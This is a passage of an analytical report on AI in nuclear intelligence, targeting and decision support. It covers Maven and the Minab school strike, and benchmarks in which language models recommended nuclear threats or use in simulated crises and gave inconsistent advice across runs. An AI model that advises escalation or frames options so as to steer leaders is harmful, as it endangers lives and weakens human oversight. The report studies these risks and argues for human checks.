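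An intercepted phone call can follow a similar path, with transcription and translation software in place of computer vision.

Generative models become useful when there are many reports to combine. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Anthropic's language model Claude scans and summarises documents for the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software. Staff may then condense the material again for a commander or political leader.

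The record of where a claim came from can disappear at any of these handovers. An analyst may write "launcher" without noting that a model suggested it. A summary may merge this morning's sharp photograph with last month's blurred one. If an analyst wrongly accepts a label, feeding that judgement back into the AI systems can reinforce the mistake.

### How a caveat disappears

In this invented example, a vision model flags a vehicle at site A, and similar reports arrive about sites B and C.

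| Stage | Text | What the next reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Model's label | Missile launcher, score 0.31 | Nothing yet |
| Analyst's report | Possible launcher at site A, low confidence; cloud hides part of the vehicle | The score |
| First summary, covering 12 reports | Possible launchers at sites A, B and C | The low confidence and the cloud |
| Second summary, for a leader | The adversary has moved launchers to three sites | All remaining doubt |

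If "low confidence" means a 30 per cent chance of a launcher at each site, the leader's sentence is probably false, even though each step looks like ordinary editing. The chance that all three sites have launchers is about 3 per cent (0.3³) if the sites are independent, and 30 per cent if the three labels are right or wrong together, perhaps because the same cloud affected all of them. The word "moved" is also new. None of the reports described any movement.

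The summaries also left out the chance that at least one of the three sites has a launcher, which is 66 per cent if each site independently has a 30 per cent chance (1 − 0.7³). "Probably a launcher at one or more of three sites, but we don't know which" would have been short, accurate and useful.

Staff were dropping caveats from reports long before language models existed. But with these models, shortening a report again takes almost no effort, and a briefer who has only the latest version can't restore what was cut earlier.

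Unlike most questions in nuclear intelligence, whether a model's summaries preserve a report's caveats can be checked against a known answer. Testers can give the model reports with known caveats, run two or three rounds of summarising, and count the caveats that remain. A safer design would store the confidence level, date and source in fields separate from the prose, which rule-based software would copy into every version.

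### Project Maven and the war in Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were collecting far more video than analysts could watch. The project produced two sets of tools: NGA Maven, which analyses imagery, and the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds and which puts imagery and many other kinds of data on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, was using the Maven Smart System to draw on 179 data sources in 2024.

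A yellow box on the user's screen marks each possible target that a vision model has found. Language models answer questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, though Lin considers AI poorly suited to judging intent.

Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. In bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The figures are too old to describe today's models, but they show that a tool's accuracy in some conditions can be far below its average, so a commander needs to know how it performs in the conditions of the day.

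Maven has spread quickly. The first contract, in 2024, already covered NORAD, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command now uses it. Taken literally, that includes STRATCOM, which commands the nuclear forces. The officers who handle nuclear warnings and plans may well get some of their information from Maven, though this doesn't show that Maven feeds into the warnings or plans themselves.

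Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports that Maven has replaced six to ten data-analysis systems. This is a real gain, because staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it, according to an interview with Drew Cukor, an early head of the project. But an error in a shared picture reaches everyone who uses it, and there are fewer separate systems whose conflicting results might reveal it.

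The underlying language model can change too. During a contract dispute in 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told its suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Palantir says its software can run on many models. A replacement might preserve caveats better or worse than Claude did, so testers would have to repeat the caveat test after every change.

The United States used Maven heavily in its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said it identified the most important targets and helped to choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they had hit 13,000 after a month. Steven Feldstein, a former State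 Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence.

### What AI did in the Minab strike

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

Early reporting mostly attributed the strike on the Minab school to human mistakes. CENTCOM officers had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to preliminary findings that Futurism quotes from the New York Times. Officials called the strike human error, although investigators were still asking whether AI had contributed. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were also examining NGA's work. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who had built the target lists before the war. The Asser Institute's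 *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve the part of Maven that runs on Claude.

*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a later Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's own inquiry. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American records still classified the site as military. An analyst had noticed changes there by 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The uncorrected entry went into Maven with other potential targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day.

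Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for identifying such problems and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm might have raised questions, but it had shrunk from ten people to one and did not review the site.

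On this evidence, the error of treating a school as a barracks came not from AI but from people, who had classified the site as military years earlier. Maven quickly passed the error on as one recommendation among many, and some of its users relied on it for a check it did not perform. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify existing failures, which fits this evidence. Agahi's account of Minab as a case of relying on "AI-generated assessments" fits less well, because the false assessment came from people.

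The account may still change, because it relies heavily on anonymous officials. The Pentagon planned to hold its report until after November's midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, and had not released it by 26 November. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a finding that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. That finding is hard to reconcile with commercial images, which show the school's separate walls and entrances by 2017 and its playground markings in 2018. Either the imagery was older than reported, or the staff failed to recognise what it showed.

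More AI could have prevented the strike, as Albergotti argues, because software comparing old and new satellite images might have caught the change. Palantir has since given Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies.

For nuclear intelligence, the most worrying detail is that the analyst noted the change in 2019, but software that combined more than 150 kinds of data didn't pass the note on. A president shown a picture that seemed similarly complete might assume that it included every recorded doubt.

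### Whether disclosure would be enough

Shanahan proposes, as a minimum, that American leaders require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

NGA already puts the label "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) on intelligence products that software has produced and distributed with no human involvement. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that the label includes a matrix showing whether software analysed the image, distributed the product or did both. Whitworth said that commanders, the secretary of defense and the president needed this information to ask further questions. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025), he said that the products that reached Cabinet-level readers were becoming more timely and relevant.

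Shanahan's rule is narrower in one way, because it covers only generative AI. In the invented example, staff would have to disclose the language model that wrote the summaries but not the vision model that first classified the vehicle as a launcher. Timing is a bigger problem. Shanahan warns that AI output written for other purposes can enter nuclear planning without attribution. By then, the person preparing the nuclear assessment may not know there is anything to disclose. Whoever first uses AI, for whatever purpose, therefore has to label the output, and the label has to stay on through every later summary.

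Even a permanent label might not make readers more careful. CENTCOM's staff knew they were using Maven, and some of them trusted the intelligence more because of it. As AI spreads, almost every product will carry a label, and leaders will learn little from seeing one.

A more useful disclosure would describe what each tool did and what a person checked. It might say, "A vision model labelled the vehicle. An analyst examined the image and had low confidence. A language model shortened the report, and nobody has compared the result with the original." The president's staff could use this detail, but it is too much for a president to read about every claim. The president mainly needs to know whether somebody has checked the claim against the original evidence. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, made a similar point to O'Connor. He thought that whether anyone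 checked the answer afterwards mattered more than whether a human or a machine made the decision.

A vision model that flags images for analysts is fairly low-risk as long as the analysts examine the images themselves. A language model that summarizes reports for leaders is high-risk during a crisis, even if its summaries are labeled as AI-generated, because there may be no time to check the original reports.

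### Why accurate tracking can be dangerous

Tracking nuclear forces can raise the risk of war even when the software makes no mistakes. Many states protect their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, by hiding missiles on mobile launchers or submarines. Shanahan says AI would be especially destabilising if it allowed a rival to find and follow these forces reliably. The rival could then hope to destroy them all in a first strike, which would give the state that owns them a reason to launch them first.

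Suppose a state has 20 mobile launchers, and an attacker destroys every one that it finds.

| Chance of finding each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | About 1 in a million |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The last nine percentage points matter far more than the forty before them, so a modest technical improvement could turn a hopeless first strike into a tempting one.

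The table generously assumes that the attacker can locate all the launchers at about the same time and hit them before they move. It also treats each search as independent, but one bank of cloud could hide ten launchers, and one breakthrough could expose all of them. Such shared causes make both complete success and disastrous failure more likely than the table indicates.

Submarines are harder to find than land-based launchers. A satellite can photograph a launcher on a road but not a submarine deep underwater, and AI can't recover a signal that no sensor has picked up. One surviving submarine may also carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. The danger is therefore greatest for states that have small arsenals and depend on land-based launchers.

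Tracking can also calm a crisis. According to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, the American company Rhombus Power told Politico that it had helped defuse a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear escalation. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible that a clear view of the bases could correct a mistaken fear of escalation. Shanahan also notes that better monitoring could help verify arms control agreements.

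### Disabling missiles before launch

Some American planners want to use such intelligence to stop missiles before they leave the ground, an approach the Pentagon calls "left of launch". The methods include cyberattacks, sabotage, and air or missile strikes on launchers. The New Republic traces the term's first public use to a 2014 memo between the heads of the Army and Navy, who wanted a more sustainable and cost-effective form of missile defence. Their case has some force, because interceptors are expensive and can miss, and a missile still on the ground is an easier target. If a hostile state with very few missiles were about to fire one, disabling that missile could save a city.

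Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected when a review under the first Trump administration made attacks on launchers part of missile defence. She argued that this amounted to a first-strike capability and that Russia and China would not accept it as defensive.

Dual phenomenology also can't confirm a threat before launch, because there is no hot plume for a satellite to detect and no flight path for a radar to follow. Analysts have to judge from signs such as fuelling and vehicle movements whether they are watching an attack, an exercise or a bluff. Rhombus, which reportedly also tracks North Korean launches for a government client, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate. That rate means little without information on how difficult the predictions were. Even a much better record would be weak grounds for a strike on nuclear forces,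 since one mistake could start the war that the strike was meant to prevent.

Cyberattacks create a similar danger, even though they look gentler. A state that discovers one sabotaged missile can't tell whether its rival wanted to stop a single launch or is about to attack the whole force. It may fire its other missiles while they still work.

### Whether concealment can keep up

States with hidden missiles will respond to better search methods by hiding the missiles better. They can build tunnels and decoys, limit radio traffic, and move launchers when no satellite is overhead. They can also run vision models on pictures of their own camouflage to find which features reveal it.

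Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. This is one developer's estimate, and it concerns a conventional battlefield, where a tool can be useful without finding everything. But the enemy was trying to hide the targets, so battlefield use is a more realistic test than a trial on vehicles that no one is trying to hide.

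The state hiding its launchers has the advantage, because it needs only a few to survive and an attacker therefore has to find nearly all of them. If the owner of the 20 launchers built four convincing decoys for each, the attacker would have 100 targets to destroy.

Launchers scattered through forests to hide them, however, are harder to guard and to reach with orders, which weakens both halves of the always/never requirement. Their owner also can't be sure that the concealment still works, because a rival that had learned to find the launchers would keep the discovery secret. A government that fears this may adopt launch on warning even if its missiles are still well hidden.

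## Assessing planning, targeting and advice to leaders

Planners turn intelligence about a rival's launchers into a nuclear option by assigning weapons to those launchers. Published ratings of the risk of using AI for this work range from manageable to high, partly because the work includes very different jobs. One program might calculate whether a bomber has enough fuel to reach a Chinese naval base, while another forecasts what China's leaders would do next. Nobody can check the forecast the way an engineer can check the fuel calculation.

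### How a plan becomes a short menu

A president can't design a nuclear strike in 15 minutes, so planners do most of the work in advance. They start with the president's guidance on what the forces should be able to do, then list the sites that matter and choose a weapon for each. They work out routes and timings and estimate the damage. Finally, they group the strikes into what the Federation of American Scientists calls "menus of options", which an officer can explain in a few sentences. A summary that short leaves out which targets the planners doubted and which alternatives they rejected.

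Adaptive planning means changing these options when events differ from what planners expected. Saltini and colleagues describe how AI could speed it up. Satellites, drones and other sensors update a database of possible targets. Software ranks the targets by threat, importance and position, and may suggest moving a weapon from one target to another. Targeting officers see the new list and the data behind it, and can override it. Once a commander decides, the network carries the new targets to the forces. After a strike, satellites and aircraft photograph the results, and the cycle starts again.

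Older planning relied on fixed flight profiles and supply arrangements, while the new tools could generate and re-rank strike options continuously. If the president approved an option at 10:04 and the software moved two warheads to different targets at 10:06, the crews could receive a properly authenticated order for a strike that the president never approved. The options therefore have to be frozen when officers brief them, and any later change should need fresh approval.

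### Rating the jobs separately

The ratings in this table depend mostly on whether anyone can check the output, and how long they have to do it.

| Job | What people can check the output against | With weeks to check | With minutes to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling data | The original records | Low | Medium to high |
| Matching weapons to targets | Weapon tests, physics and a second program | Low | Medium |
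| Assessing damage | Conventional strikes with confirmed results | Low | High after a nuclear strike |
| Predicting an adversary's response | A few past crises, none of which became a nuclear war | Medium | High |
| Ranking options | Nothing, because the order depends on leaders' values | Medium | High |

**Assembling data.** Experts at the Federation's workshop said AI could improve planning only if it had a great deal of data on both sides' forces, geography and likely threats, and that the data should come from real-world observation, not theory. Searching for outdated records, like the one behind the Minab strike, is one of the better uses of AI because the software only has to point a person to the right file. The risk is higher if the software can add targets itself.

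**Matching weapons to targets.** Imagine two weapons with these chances of destroying two targets:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon A | 90% | 80% |
| Weapon B | 85% | 30% |

Sending weapon A to its easiest target leaves weapon B with the target it is poorly suited to, and the pair destroys 1.2 targets on average. Swapping the targets raises the average to 1.65. Real plans have far more targets, but established algorithms can solve this kind of pairing problem exactly, so a learned model would add little.

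A model might help to estimate the percentages, for example by predicting how well an air defence will work, but wrong estimates can lead to a worse plan. If weapon A's real chance of destroying target 2 is 30 per cent, the swap destroys 1.15 targets on average, fewer than the original plan. The algorithm will also leave out civilian deaths unless somebody includes them in the calculation.

**Assessing damage.** A vision model can learn from photographs of conventional strikes whose results people later confirmed on the ground. It would have much less data on nuclear strikes, and smoke, fires and broken sensors could make the site hard to see. If the model wrongly reported that a target had survived, the error could prompt a second nuclear strike on it. Saltini and colleagues expect intelligence analysts to review these findings. The analysts should do so before a finding changes the target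 list.

### The case for predicting an adversary's response

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, makes the fullest recent case for using AI here, in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026). He is concerned that planners have to predict an enemy's reactions whether or not they have good tools. In a war with China, American commanders might want to hit strategic targets with conventional weapons, and would have to judge whether China would retaliate with nuclear ones. If China used a nuclear weapon first, the president might ask for a nuclear response likely to end the war without widening it. Peters doesn't want AI to authorise nuclear use or choose targets.

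Peters proposes a model that would combine profiles of Chinese leaders with China's assumed objectives, both sides' forces and how much each side has at stake. Asked about a conventional attack that destroyed a naval base on Hainan island, it might give these odds:

| China's response | Probability |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| Nothing | 20% |
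| A nuclear strike on the American base in Guam | 10% |
| A nuclear strike on Hawaii | 2% |

Commanders would treat the forecast as "a single input" among several. His best point is that the model only has to be better than the people who would otherwise guess, and if it is, he thinks not using it would be irresponsible. A model could also make planners write down their assumptions, so that colleagues can dispute them, and could suggest reactions that none of them had considered.

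STRATCOM has made a broader case for AI in decision support. General Cotton said in 2024 that AI could give leaders more "decision space", but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Saltini and colleagues note that the command's 2025 statement to Congress was the first with a section on AI and NC3. In it, STRATCOM called AI central to modernising NC3, including decision support, and left the final judgement on nuclear use to people. Cotton's successor, Admiral Correll, speaks more about competition. In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he says the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly, for uses including planning and command, will have a "profound, possibly existential advantage".

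Peters's argument rests on an "if" that would be hard to verify. Suppose one model puts the chance of a strike on Hawaii at 2 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent. If the United States attacks Hainan and no strike follows, the evidence favours the first model only slightly, by 0.98 to 0.90. It would take about 35 such crises, all without a strike on Hawaii, to favour it by 20 to 1. Keay and Peters concede in *Learning to Love the Bomb?* (2025) that any conclusions about limited nuclear war are provisional because nobody has fought one, and suggest that war games and AI could help to fill the gap. These methods can produce more scenarios, but not the real outcomes needed to test a model's predictions.

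Developers could test a language model on past crises, but its training data probably includes how they ended. Testing it on conventional conflicts would be worthwhile too, although a good record there might not carry over to a crisis in which leaders fear losing their country within the hour.

The precision of the invented forecast can mislead. Its four probabilities add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no probability for a cyberattack, a strike on satellites or a secret offer to negotiate. The result also depends on the assumption about what China has at stake. If changing that assumption raised the estimated chance of a nuclear response from 3 to 40 per cent, planners would mainly learn that they need to know more about China's stakes.

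This kind of model is therefore reasonable for peacetime planning, where it can help find overlooked reactions and test assumptions. Giving its percentages to a president during a war is less reasonable, particularly if it is a language model, since such models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of the simulated crises described in *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026). The Federation's workshop also listed predicting an adversary's behaviour and estimating what the adversary believes about one's own side as risky forms of decision support.

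### Would leaders get more time?

The claim that AI gives leaders more time to decide has five premises:

1. Leaders have too little time to decide well.
2. Staff spend part of the available time on work that software could do faster.
3. Checking the software's output takes less time than the software saves.
4. Leaders get the saved minutes and use them to deliberate.
5. The adversary doesn't respond in a way that cancels the gain.

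Leaders facing a missile attack would have little time to decide. Political scientist Nathan Orlando puts the window at as little as three minutes for the most advanced delivery systems, according to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian-language news report on his work. Faster staff work can't make three minutes long enough for a sound decision, so the case for AI is stronger when the missiles are further away, which leaves more time.

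It is less clear how much work is left for software to speed up. The menu is prepared in advance to save time in a crisis, and Saltini and colleagues report that American command centres already have software that rapidly presents options and their consequences. AI would help most if the president wanted an option that wasn't on the menu.

In that case, checking could use up most of the time saved. Suppose missiles will land in 20 minutes, and confirming the attack and sending an order take 11. If staff need five minutes to adapt an option, the president has four minutes to think. Software that adapts it in one minute would leave eight. But if officers then spend three minutes checking the new option, the president has five, only one more than before. Skipping the check would restore the other three minutes, but the president would then be considering a strike that nobody had examined.

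As with early warning, procedures have to reserve any extra time for deliberation. Peters quotes Cotton's 2025 testimony that AI would "enable and accelerate decision-making", which seems to conflict with the "decision space" he promised in 2024. The two statements are compatible if AI speeds up only the staff work.

### Why faster planning may shorten deliberation

The premise about the adversary holds fairly well once missiles are in the air, because a rival's planning software can't make them arrive any sooner. The premise is much weaker in the days before a launch, when the two sides may already be fighting a conventional war.

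Suppose each side in that war needs 12 hours to plan its response to each move by the other. One side buys software that cuts this to two hours. Its opponent now has two hours before the next move instead of 12, so it buys similar software. Both sides have saved ten hours of staff work but have less time to notice that the war is getting close to nuclear use. Correll's talk of an existential advantage helps explain why neither side would want to be slower.

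The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz describe a further danger in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). If AI speeds up conventional war, a state may fear rapid defeat and automate part of its nuclear command as insurance.

A government could avoid this by planning faster and still acting at its old pace, which would give it ten spare hours to reconsider. But it would have to believe that its rival wouldn't use those hours to strike first, and in a war it might not believe that. So AI could plausibly give leaders a few more minutes during a missile attack while taking away hours in which they could still prevent one.

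### Gaining time without AI

Participants in the Federation's workshop pointed out that governments can create decision time in other ways, some of them less risky than AI.

Changing nuclear doctrine would give leaders the most extra time to decide, more than any planning software can. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends moving away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. A president who has decided not to launch before the first warheads land no longer faces a deadline set by their flight time, and could have hours to decide instead of 15 minutes.

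Under this option, missiles in silos might not survive, so the country would have to rely more on its submarines and on communications that still work after an attack. Leaders might not survive either, so someone would need the authority to act in their place. A state with few submarines could find these risks too great. The United States has many, so anyone who proposes using AI to save it a few minutes should explain why this option is worse.

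Organisational changes are smaller and cheaper. A president could study the options in peacetime instead of seeing them for the first time during an attack. Planners could reduce the options to a few that differ in ways a president would care about. Staff could also rehearse with a president who asks for something unexpected, which would show whether the computing or the conversation causes the delay.

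### How a menu can steer the choice

Air Force Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara told TWZ that a human, the president, would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, but this promise doesn't cover the software that selects the information the president sees.

The wording of advice can by itself affect a leader's choice. In Peters's example, an officer could tell the president that attacking Hainan carries a 12 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation, or an 88 per cent chance of avoiding it. Both statements are accurate, but psychologists have long known that people often choose differently depending on which they hear. People also tend to favour the default option on a menu, and a moderate option looks more attractive beside an extreme one.

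Ranking is a stronger influence because it can hide a political judgement inside a number. In a hypothetical example, software gives each option up to 100 points for military effect and up to 100 for avoiding escalation, then combines them into a single score.

| Option | Military effect | Avoiding escalation | Total if military effect counts for 10% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 98 | **88** | 49 | 29 |
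| Limited conventional strike | 50 | 85 | 82 | **68** | 61 |
| Large nuclear strike | 95 | 20 | 28 | 58 | **73** |

Each option ranks first under one of the three weightings, even though the facts don't change. Choosing the weighting is therefore close to choosing the response, and an engineer may have set the weighting years earlier. A learned model might not have a weighting that anyone could find and read.

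Leaving an option out has an even stronger effect, because a frightened president may not think of it. Every menu should therefore include the option to wait. Officers should present the options unranked, give each probability in both forms and say which options the software rejected. Planners could also ask a second team to build a menu from the same information without AI. If the two menus differ greatly, the president's advisers should know.

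Human staff also steer leaders, sometimes on purpose. Some of the Federation's participants thought AI could correct for this by giving a more balanced analysis. It might, but a biased general has colleagues who know his views and can argue with him, while one piece of software could frame the choice the same way for everyone in the conference. The participants broadly agreed on the need for more psychological research on how people react to different framings and patterns of options, with and without AI.

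### Perimeter and the idea of delegated launch

A person still makes the final choice with all these tools, whereas delegated launch takes that choice away from national leaders and, in the extreme case, from people altogether.

The best-known precedent is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that once someone had activated it, a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If the sensors detected one, the system checked its communications link to the leadership. A dead link counted as a sign that the leaders had been killed, and the system then transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

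Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but not the launch. It ran on fixed rules and needed evidence of an actual explosion, so a false satellite warning like the one in 1983 could not have triggered it alone. Its weakness was the second test, since a communications link can fail while the leaders are alive, especially after a nuclear explosion. Saltini and colleagues call this kind of design "fail-deadly" because a loss of communications can lead to an automated response.

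Perimeter may also have had a calming effect, because leaders who are confident that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Russia may still operate Perimeter in some form. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* takes the view that it remains in service, for use when the world is "already ending".

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin called for an American Dead Hand in 2019, and again in March 2024 in *America Needs a Dead Hand More Than Ever*. They worry that new weapons, such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy nuclear cruise missiles, leave so little time that a surprise attack could kill the president or cripple NC3 before anyone ordered retaliation. An enemy who knew that retaliation was automatic would have less reason to attack.

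Their critics point to false alarms. Orlando cites one from 5 October 1960, when a radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. The radar's signals had bounced off the Moon, which was rising over Norway. This is a strong objection to a machine that launches on warning, but a much weaker one to a machine that waits for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did. Waiting has a different drawback for Lowther and McGiffin, because the machine would have to survive the attack before it could respond.

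Schwartz and Horowitz also cite the risks of hacking and malfunction. A small annual risk adds up over time. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake each year would have about a 3 per cent chance of doing so over 30 years.

Critics also doubt that the United States needs such a system. Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, two former American officials, discuss in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States doesn't. American submarines would probably survive a first strike, but an order would still have to reach them. Lowther and McGiffin are right that this link is vulnerable, but the United States can strengthen it with airborne command posts and rules for passing authority to another person, without building a machine that can start a nuclear war.

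### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

Lowther and McGiffin want automation for deterrence, but Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether an aggressor could use it for blackmail, in work first presented in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025). They ran three experiments in Britain with the same basic scenario. In 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia.

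In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Participants in both versions read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. Those given the automated version also read that intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened, and said whether Britain should join an intervention.

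| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 members of Parliament |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Effect of automation on the expected chance of nuclear use | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | None (about 39% in both versions) |
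| Effect on support for intervening | Down | Down, but not statistically significant | Down about 9 percentage points |
| Effect on the expected chance of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

In their first experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz stated outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the second experiment because it might have exaggerated the effect. The public still found the automated threat more believable.

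The politicians were less willing to intervene against an automated threat, even though they thought it no more likely to end in nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The sample was also small, at 117 people, and because they had all read both versions, some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

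The effects were modest. In the first experiment, 20 per cent of the public strongly opposed intervening against the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary one, but between 42 and 47 per cent supported intervening in both cases. Automation also did not increase support for military spending, which Schwartz and Horowitz had expected to be one of its disadvantages for Russia.

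The experiments differ most from a real crisis in that participants knew the automated system was on. A real government would have to judge whether Putin was bluffing. He would have good reason to bluff, because he could get some of the benefit of automation without giving up control, and he would be unlikely to share the source code to prove his claim. Schwartz and Horowitz think that even a moderate suspicion that his claim was true might make a government hesitate. A state could therefore gain from claiming to have automated its launch system, and its rivals might plan for the worst without ever learning whether the system existed.

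## Testing language models in simulated nuclear crises

Several research groups have tested language models as nuclear advisers by putting them in invented crises and recording what they recommend. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the best-known of these experiments. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), he said the results matter because models already advise human strategists. He doesn't think anyone is about to let a chatbot launch missiles.

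Payne reports nuclear use in 95 per cent of his games, while in a larger study models recommended it in under 2 per cent of their answers. Much of this difference comes from what the researchers counted and what their rules rewarded.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, is the larger study. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios. Of these, 76 concern how far a state should escalate in a crisis. The rest cover arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The team varied the country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times.

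In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among no escalation, a threat of conventional force, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. ERNIE chose one of the two nuclear options least often, in 8 per cent of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23 per cent. Both are Chinese models. Across all the models, nearly all of the nuclear choices were threats, and Claude never recommended nuclear use.

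A model's restraint in a crisis did not always extend to other questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in escalation, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Gemini had the highest rates of recommending both "no escalation" (58 per cent of answers) and nuclear use (1.9 per cent). A single score for how hawkish a model is would not show either pattern.

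The most important result for anyone buying an adviser is how often the models changed their answers to the same escalation prompt.

| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, others not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
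| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Many of these changes were small, such as a switch from threatening conventional force to using it. But for 11 per cent of prompts, a model recommended no escalation in one run and a nuclear option in another.

The researchers shuffled the options on every run, so some of the variation may come from the order of the options. Order mattered little in the escalation questions, but in the arms control questions Llama picked the second of the two options 65 per cent of the time. Jensen and colleagues don't regard this as a major concern for their results, but it would be a serious fault in a model used as an adviser.

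### Why a moderate average is not enough

Suppose a model is given the same crisis repeatedly and recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five and restraint in the other four. The crisis does not change between runs, so leaders cannot use the variation to decide what to do. The model's advice is moderate on average, but a president's staff would probably ask only once. If two offices each asked the same question once, they would have a 32 per cent chance of getting conflicting advice (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). An officer who already wanted to make a nuclear threat could ask ten times and have an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one answer in favour (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

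Five matching answers are weak evidence that a model is stable. A model that recommends restraint 80% of the time would do so five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Human advisers disagree too, but a president can ask them for their reasons and may know their views from earlier meetings. Staff could run a model 100 times and report how the answers split, which would be better than reporting one answer, but leaders might mistake how often the model gives an answer for the chance that the answer is right. Engineers can also remove most of the randomness from a model's output, so that it repeats its answer when the prompt is identical. A small change in wording could still reverse the advice, and staff would be less likely to notice that the advice is unstable.

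Consistency doesn't make advice good, either. Gemini was the most consistent model in escalation and also the one that recommended nuclear use most often.

### Payne's simulated crises

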